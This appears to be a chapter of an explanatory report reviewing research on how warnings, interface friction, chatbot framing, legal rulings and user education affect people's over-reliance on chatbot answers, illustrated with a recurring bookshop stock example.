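A telephone number beside an answer helps only people who think to call it. Developers can prompt users to check an answer by adding a warning, or a step they must complete before they see or accept the answer. A fixed warning adds almost no time, but some extra steps nearly double the time people spend on a chatbot's advice.

### A warning on every answer

ChatGPT displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this warning with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases, each written to fit either of two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each. They then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time,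 compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

The trial can't rule out a real effect in either direction. Its margin of error runs from less than half the odds of switching without the warning to more than two and a half times those odds. So few students switched without the warning that there was little switching for it to reduce. The trial also couldn't measure over-reliance, because the researchers deliberately made the cases ambiguous and neither diagnosis was simply wrong.

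*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested warnings about AI on readers of a misleading article. In the first experiment, with 603 American adults, most groups read a one-sided case, written mostly by ChatGPT, for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. People who read it agreed more than people who didn't with claims such as that lower taxes on high earners would help all of society. ChatGPT's own warning, added after the article, changed neither that agreement nor general trust in AI. A 174-word passage before the article, which explained that AI can repeat biases and produce false claims, lowered trust in AI, but the article still influenced these readers about as much as it did the others.

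The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. A longer warning beforehand again lowered trust, but its small effect on agreement could have been due to chance. A 77-word correction after the article did lower agreement. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. Among people who got both the warning and the correction, the researchers could no longer detect the article's influence. However, when Spearing and colleagues compared the two directly, the correction did not clearly work better than the long warning. Writing such a correction also requires someone who knows which claims are false. The bookseller gave the customer a correction like this, and the customer rejected it.

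A warning on every answer can't help a user decide which answers to doubt, because it is as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. Its likelihood ratio, as used in the earlier bookshop calculation, is 1.

When every answer carries a warning, a user who takes it seriously has to make many checks to find each error. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them about what shops have in stock. It gets 40 of those 100 wrong, and 36 of the other 900. A user who checks every answer makes 1,000 checks to find 76 errors, or about 13 checks per error. If the warning appears only on the answers about stock, the user makes 100 checks and finds 40 errors, or 2.5 checks per error. That user misses the other 36 errors, but few people would make 1,000 checks anyway.

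### A warning about a particular weakness

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested warnings about where an AI tended to fail. They recruited 225 people to sort 30 items each: hotel reviews into real and fake, satellite images by type of land, or photographs of birds by species. For each task, one group worked alone and a second saw suggestions from a simulated AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third group saw the same suggestions, plus a warning on ten items of a kind the AI handled badly. One example was a warning that the AI confused two bird species 80% of the time.

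In the review and bird tasks, people who had the AI and the warnings were more accurate overall than people working alone, but not clearly more accurate than people who had the AI without the warnings. In the satellite image task, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, neither the AI nor the warnings clearly changed overall accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues overstate these results when they describe the study as showing better error detection and reliance in all three tasks.

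The warning helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker. Without it, people using the AI did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they accepted the AI's mistakes. The warning removed that harm, since people who knew that the AI mixed up the two birds could look at the photograph and decide for themselves.

The warnings on fake reviews had no such effect. One gave the AI's accuracy as 20% for reviews with more than three exclamation marks. People who saw it could have done well by choosing the opposite of the AI's suggestion, but they were no more accurate on those reviews than people without the warning. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to overrule it. A warning about stock that only cast doubt on the answer would have the same weakness, because the customer can't see the shelf.

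The warnings didn't noticeably change how helpful people found the AI, how much they trusted it or whether they would use it again. But each group had only 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

Cabrera and colleagues designed their warnings to be short, to help people act and to appear only where errors are common or serious. A warning for questions about stock could read:

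"This assistant can't see shops' stock or order lists and often gets them wrong. Before you travel, ring the shop with the author and title. If the staff have looked, go by what they found."

The last sentence is for people like the bookshop customer, who already have a better answer and must decide whether to accept it. Developers who have tested the chatbot on real stock questions should replace "often" with the measured error rate. Developers should also remove the warning once the chatbot has a working connection to the shop's records, or people will learn to ignore it.

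A shop or library that can't change the chatbots its customers use can still put a notice like this on its website or beside the till.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing demands more of the user. It adds a step to the interface that makes people think before they see or accept a machine's answer. The best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT and used a simulated AI. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In a quarter of the meals, the AI identified the wrong ingredient to replace.

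The researchers tested three ways of slowing people down and analysed results from 199 participants. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. The third made them wait 30 seconds while a message said the AI was processing the image. For comparison, other screens showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

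When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary screens and 48% of the time with the extra step. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary screens and 27% with the extra step. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same meals, so the extra step reversed less than half of the drop in accuracy.

Across all the meals, the extra step made no clear difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was right on about three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that the extra step lowered people's accuracy on those meals from roughly 72% to 67%. That drop cancelled most of the gain on the meals the AI got wrong.

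The three designs did about equally well, though the experiment was too small to rule out differences between them. If they also do equally well elsewhere, a button is a better choice than a delay, because with a 30-second delay, someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day would spend ten minutes waiting.

People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit most from the extra step. With it, they followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 57% of the time, down from 77%. Among the others, the rate fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Those who enjoy hard thinking were also less keen to use the system with the extra step, rating their wish to use it at 3.44 out of 5, compared with 3.75 without the step. The others' ratings hardly differed. Buçinca and colleagues worry that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. That concern depends partly on which measure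 is used, because both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and an implied answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three measures directly. They recruited 400 Americans, who each answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, participants read advice from GPT-4o and could change their minds. Some saw the advice as it was. Others saw it with one of these changes:

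- A disclaimer at the end reminded people to verify the advice, because the chatbot might not know their full situation.
- Red and pink highlighting marked the words to which the model had assigned a low probability.
- The advice argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out which answer it supported.

The table shows how often people adopted the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their first answer. The last column, calculated from the group averages, measures how well people told right advice from wrong.

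| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.3 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.4 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.5 |

Highlighting and the implied answer reduced over-reliance most. People who saw them also followed correct advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following correct and incorrect advice.

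This result is surprising because the disclaimer was the same on every answer, so it couldn't show people which advice was wrong. It may have made them reread the question, and an LSAT question contains everything needed to find the mistake. But a customer can't check a chatbot's claim about a shop's stock by rereading it.

The result may also be a fluke. It was one of 36 comparisons in the main results, and with that many, one or two would usually look significant by chance. On the bean jars, none of the three measures clearly improved the same balance. Neither Kıyak and colleagues nor Spearing and colleagues found that a short warning changed what people did, though neither study used questions that people could answer by rereading.

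The implied answer had the largest drawbacks. For the jars, it left out the last step of the calculation, which many people seem not to have bothered to do. The share who moved at all towards a bad estimate fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards a good one also fell, from 91% to 67%. Relative to the time they had spent on their first guess, people spent nearly twice as long on this advice as on plain advice. Highlighting also added time, while the disclaimer added hardly any. All three measures made the advice seem less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate.

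All the participants, including those who saw plain advice, answered the question before seeing any advice. Answering first is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so Bo and colleagues measured what each change added for people who had already thought about the question, which most people who ask a chatbot about a book haven't done.

### Steps that make people less careful

An extra step can also make over-reliance worse. Many chatbots now ask clarifying questions before they answer, such as whether the user would rather fit a lock or pay somebody to do it. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested these questions on 180 people, half of whom received them. Each person planned three everyday purchases or outings with a simulated assistant. In two of the three plans, the assistant broke a requirement visible on the screen. One plan gave a two-week delivery time for a lock that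 had to be fitted within a week.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |

People who answered the questions were more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better. They were about as good as the others at telling correct plans from flawed ones, but more likely to accept both. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because their plans matched preferences they had just stated. But the questions also seem to have drawn their attention away from errors on the same subject. People who answered the questions accepted 60% of flawed plans when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it concerned something else.

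In practice, clarifying questions can also prevent errors by giving the chatbot facts it needs. The experiment excluded this benefit by fixing the number of errors. The risk of over-reliance is greater when the chatbot lacks a fact that the user can't supply. For example, if a chatbot that can't see a bookshop's stock asks whether a customer wants the hardback or the paperback and then says the shop has that edition, the customer may assume the chatbot has checked.

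How a chatbot presents itself can also matter. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan mock-ups of chatbots that spoke in four ways. The workers chose between pairs of chatbots, then judged whether they would follow four pieces of advice, some of which were wrong. The counts below combine the study's easy and difficult cases and were calculated from its published percentages.

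| How the chatbot presented its advice | Times preferred, out of 61 | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As plain information | 22 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| As what most local health workers do | 36 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| As a story about a fellow worker | 53 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| As official health department guidance | 11 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The workers liked the friendly storyteller best and followed nearly all of its wrong advice. They liked the official voice least and rejected nearly all of its wrong advice, but followed most of its correct advice. Several said the formal tone made them slow down and compare the advice with their training.

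The numbers are small, and the framing changed more than the tone. A false statement about health department guidelines contradicts what the workers learned in training, whereas a story about a colleague who gave up persuading a family could be true even if the colleague was wrong to give up. The official framing therefore gave trained workers a claim they could check. It might well have the opposite effect on the bookshop customer, who had no training to compare it with and already thought highly of the AI. Wadhwa and colleagues also measured what people said they would do with a mock-up, not what they did on a visit.

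### Why companies hesitate to add friction

The results of most of these experiments give companies a commercial reason to avoid the more effective measures. People found advice less helpful with Bo and colleagues' changes, and the health workers disliked the chatbot whose errors they caught. With clarifying questions, people were more satisfied but checked less. Buçinca and colleagues expect systems with cognitive forcing to attract fewer users for this reason. This evidence is indirect because it comes from participants' ratings, not from companies' sales or internal decisions.

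Advertising can also undermine warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually promotes the same tool as reliable, which invites people to treat its answers as already checked. Regulators have acted against some of these claims. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order under which DoNotPay paid $193,000 for marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

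Slowing down every answer can also take more of users' time than the prevented mistakes justify. Suppose a 30-second delay reduces the share of wrong answers that people follow by 16 percentage points, as the extra steps did for wrong ingredients. If two in 100 answers are wrong, the delay prevents about one mistake per 300 answers, and users wait roughly two and a half hours in total. If the delay applies only to stock questions, and 40 in 100 of those answers are wrong, users wait about eight minutes for each mistake prevented. That wait is worthwhile if it avoids a wasted trip across town, provided the delay doesn't make people reject many right answers. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving the strongest measures for the few cases where they are likely to help.

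### What a disclaimer does in law

A company may also post a disclaimer to protect itself. The best-known ruling on a company's own chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could book a flight and claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later told him that the airline did not allow this.

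Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but he didn't open it. Business Law Today reports that the tribunal still found in his favour, holding that a customer doesn't have to double-check one part of a company's website against another.

Air Canada also argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). He found that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that this made the false answer a negligent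 misrepresentation. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* came from a small-claims tribunal, so it has little force as a precedent. It also concerned a link to correct information, so it doesn't settle whether a prominent warning would have protected the airline. Warnings did help the chatbot's maker in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), where a Georgia state court dismissed a radio host's claim that ChatGPT had defamed him by inventing an accusation of embezzlement. The court's reasons included ChatGPT's warnings about errors and the fact that the journalist who received the false statement hadn't believed it. The cases also differ because Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and lost money by acting on it.

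Courts have also held users responsible for chatbot errors they passed on. Blanchard and colleagues list cases in which judges penalised lawyers for filing citations that a chatbot had made up. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), also in British Columbia, a lawyer had to pay costs and review all her files. The courts held that the lawyers had a professional duty to check the citations, and did not accept the tool's mistake as an excuse.

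The bookseller's position differs from Air Canada's because the shop didn't run the chatbot that the customer believed. A shop that puts a chatbot on its own website takes on more risk. If the chatbot promises a customer a book that the shop can't get, a warning that it can make mistakes may not be enough to protect the shop.

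## Teaching people when to check

A warning or a delay works only in the program that includes it, but someone who has learned when to check can use that skill with any chatbot. A lesson has to help people recognise when a chatbot probably lacks the fact they need, find someone who has it, and decide whether checking is worth the trouble. Knowing that chatbots make mistakes isn't enough, since the bookshop customer might have agreed that they do and still believed the answer.

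### A short routine

Before acting on a chatbot's answer, a user can ask three questions:

1. Could the chatbot have got this fact? It probably could if many people have written about it. If the fact is local, recent, private or about the user personally, the chatbot needs a live record or details from the user.
2. Who or what else could know, without relying on a chatbot?
3. What would a mistake cost, and could the user put it right?

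This is how the routine works on three questions.

| | Does the shop have this book? | Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets? | When did Constantinople fall to the Ottomans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the chatbot have got the fact? | Only from the shop's stock record | The general advice, yes, but not the user's doses, illnesses or other medicines | Yes, from countless books and websites |
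| Who else could know? | The shop's staff | A pharmacist or doctor | Any good encyclopaedia |
| What would a mistake cost? | A wasted trip | Possibly a serious illness | Nothing in conversation, a reprint in a book |
| What to do | Ring the shop, unless it is very close | Ask the pharmacist | Accept 1453, but look it up before printing it |

The chatbot's answer to the drug question needs checking even if it is very probably right. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the answer is wrong for this user, a pharmacist would notice the mistake nine times out of ten, and asking takes ten minutes. By the earlier rule for when to check, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would take up more than about 18.5 hours of the user's time, and a hospital stay would take up much more than that.

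A less famous date would also need more care. The year a village school opened may appear in only one parish record, but a chatbot's guess would look as exact as 1453. The first question is therefore the hardest to teach. The people Marcoccia and colleagues asked about hairstyles in films rarely seem to have noticed that hardly anyone writes such details down.

Before they check, users should also decide which source they will accept if the answers differ. Otherwise they may get a better answer and reject it, as the bookshop customer did.

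### Lessons about which questions to ask

The best evidence that a short lesson can make people more careful with some questions than with others comes from health research. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had no university education. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch an animation of nearly four minutes, look at seven images with the same content, or read an unrelated page about healthy eating.

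The lesson's main message was that general questions are safer to ask than questions that need a clinician's judgement. Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT each of seven questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). One lower-risk question was "What is gout?", and one higher-risk question was whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for gout.

| Average score | Animation | Images | No lesson |
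|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lesson lowered trust in ChatGPT but didn't discourage people from asking the safer questions. People without the lesson already preferred asking the safer ones by 0.77 points, and the animation roughly doubled that gap to 1.52. The animation may have worked better than the images partly because people had to stay on its page for nearly four minutes, compared with one minute for the images.

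The study measured intentions, which people don't always act on. Participants didn't ask ChatGPT any questions or see any of its answers. They also gave their ratings right after the lesson, so some of the effect may come from remembering what they had just seen.

The lesson also taught people to avoid some questions rather than check the answers. Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, which presents the teaching material, advises against asking ChatGPT for a diagnosis but accepts asking it to simplify information from a trusted source. A list of safe and unsafe topics goes out of date as chatbots improve. Teaching people to ask whether the chatbot could have got the fact should stay useful for longer, since even a very capable model can't check a shop's shelves without a connection to the shop.

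### Lessons tested on wrong answers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) measured reliance directly, by having 36 Estonian students in their last year of school solve eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and four of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 19 students chosen at random spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it, with examples of its hallucinations. The others read only a general introduction.

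The students who had read about ChatGPT's failings followed 48.7% of its wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of its right answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, a difference harder to explain by chance. These averages give a d′, which measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 0.4 for the students who had read about the failings and 0.7 for the others.

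The text may simply have put students off ChatGPT, which would fit the results fairly well. Puppart and Aru doubt this because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance did fall a little, and with only 36 students the true fall could have been as large as the rise in under-reliance. The evidence on short texts is also mixed. In an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), which Puppart and Aru cite, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

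More time and practice may help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised predicting whether a question would get a good answer, judging the answer and improving the question. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems. The researchers suggested a question to ask for each problem, but half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

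The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop used 51.5% of the poor suggested questions unchanged, compared with 66.7% for the 40 pupils who had not attended. When they used one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9%. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better marks (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3). They were not clearly better at telling good suggested questions from poor ones (a d′ of 0.53 compared with 0.28, a difference that could be due to chance).

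The school assigned whole classes to groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The results also provide little evidence about verification, which the workshop did not cover.

A full course can do much more, at least on a test. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* describes trials of ten lessons on judging health claims, with 11,344 students at 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. At the end of the term, the share of students who passed a test of critical thinking about health was about 33 percentage points higher in the schools that taught the lessons. The course wasn't about chatbots, and passing a test differs from checking a claim at home.

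### Trained doctors still follow errors

A chatbot's mistakes can still mislead people after 20 hours of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

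The researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations that half of the doctors received for three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose recommendations had no errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, the adjusted gap in the cases with errors was about 28 points. The doctors who received errors also made the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

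The trial doesn't show that the training failed, because all the doctors were trained, whether or not they saw errors, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. A later trial of 72 doctors with AI training, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that other measures can help doctors who are already trained. Those who saw the chatbot's recommendations with ratings of its accuracy, including one for each case, scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

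Teaching doctors simply to distrust chatbots would have a drawback too. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, doctors trained to use language models scored 27.5 points higher when they could consult one than colleagues who used conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who consulted it, so they may have rejected some of its good advice.

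### Knowing about AI and overrating one's results

People who know more about AI are not necessarily better at judging how well they do with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 Americans use ChatGPT to solve 20 reasoning problems from the law school entrance test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison group from an earlier study who worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by four points. Participants with higher AI literacy judged their scores less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge were more confident. A second study, with 452 people, found the same pattern even though the researchers paid participants for judging their scores accurately.

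This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect how the researchers measured literacy. Their questionnaire asked people to rate their own understanding and skills, and someone who rates those generously may also rate a test score generously. People can also overestimate their score without following a wrong answer. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. That is plausible, since someone can know how a model predicts the next word without knowing whether it has had access to a shop's stock list.

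Many evaluations of teaching have the same weakness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, of which only three test what people can do and the rest ask people to judge themselves. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people took a lesson in which they played the part of a model in training. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in a control group, but trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups. Puppart and Aru's students said they had learned more about how to use ChatGPT wisely, yet they rejected more of its right answers. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' opinions of their own abilities didn't predict their marks. To find out whether a lesson worked, a school should therefore give pupils a mixture of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they follow.

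### Lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a web page to find out what independent sources say about it or its claims. The name comes from research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, who watched students, historians and professional fact-checkers evaluate information online. As *ReadProbe* (2023) recounts, the students and historians tended to stay on a page and read it closely. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to search, and they reached more accurate judgements in less time.

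Teachers often use a version called SIFT, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes in four steps: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context.

Lateral reading has worked fairly well with websites. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) cites a large, district-wide field study in American high school government classes, in which lateral reading significantly improved students' judgement of online content. Merely making lateral reading easier has had less consistent results. *A Comparative Evaluation of Interventions Against Misinformation* (2022) tested an interactive checklist with shortcuts to outside evidence. The checklist had a noticeable effect in Germany but not in the United States, and participants in both countries found its search for fact-checks unhelpful.

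These studies asked people to judge web pages, which a reader can often accept or dismiss after looking up who runs the site. But a chatbot's reputation helps little in judging a particular answer, so the user has to check the claim itself. If the answer cites a source, the last step of SIFT is the most useful, because the user can open the source and see whether it supports the claim.

Lateral reading fails when no independent source exists. If a shop doesn't publish its stock, a customer can't find out by searching whether an item is on the shelf today and has to telephone.

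Checking an answer against other sources also fails when those sources repeat a chatbot, as Google did with the Quora bot's answer about the Mogwai album cover. Three pages that agree may all be repeating one chatbot's mistake. For an older fact, the user can look for a book or archived page from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For a newer one, going to whoever keeps the record is safer, such as the court that issued a ruling or the journal that supposedly published an article.

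### Checking without suspicion

People who think highly of chatbots have little reason to check their answers if checking implies distrust. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that people should check routinely, as a careful writer proofreads. With that habit, the bookshop customer could have kept thinking the AI was smarter than the staff and still let them look the book up.

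Pyae supports the argument with a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users, 67% of whom agreed that they double-check information from a chatbot before acting on it. How strongly respondents agreed was unrelated to how much they said they trusted chatbots (the correlation was 0.01, where −1 would mean that more trust always went with less checking).

The result depends partly on five people who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions, which suggests that they weren't reading them. By giving trust and checking the same rating, they pushed the correlation upwards. Without them, it was −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. This could still be chance, but it also fits a modest tendency for people with more trust to check less. Pyae accepts that the survey can't rule out a small link, and that measuring trust and checking with one question each may have hidden part of it.

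The survey also relied on self-reports, and people who know they ought to check may say they do even if they don't. In Pew Research Center's browsing records, people clicked on a source in 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary, which gives some reason to doubt the self-reports. Most of Pyae's participants were students, and about three quarters were in computing or engineering. The survey didn't record whether their checks caught any mistakes.

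Other research suggests that trust does matter when the chatbot is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more, or knew them better, were less likely to reach the right answer after the chatbot gave a wrong one. When the chatbot was right, trust helped. However, telling people to be suspicious is a poor remedy. In an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse over time. Calls for scepticism didn't improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318, the German research centre behind the study.

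Pyae's case for routine checking is therefore still good advice, though the survey doesn't show that trust is irrelevant. Because most answers aren't worth the time it takes to check them, deciding by the kind of question is more practical than checking everything. A customer would then ring the shop about stock even if the chatbot's last ten answers were good.
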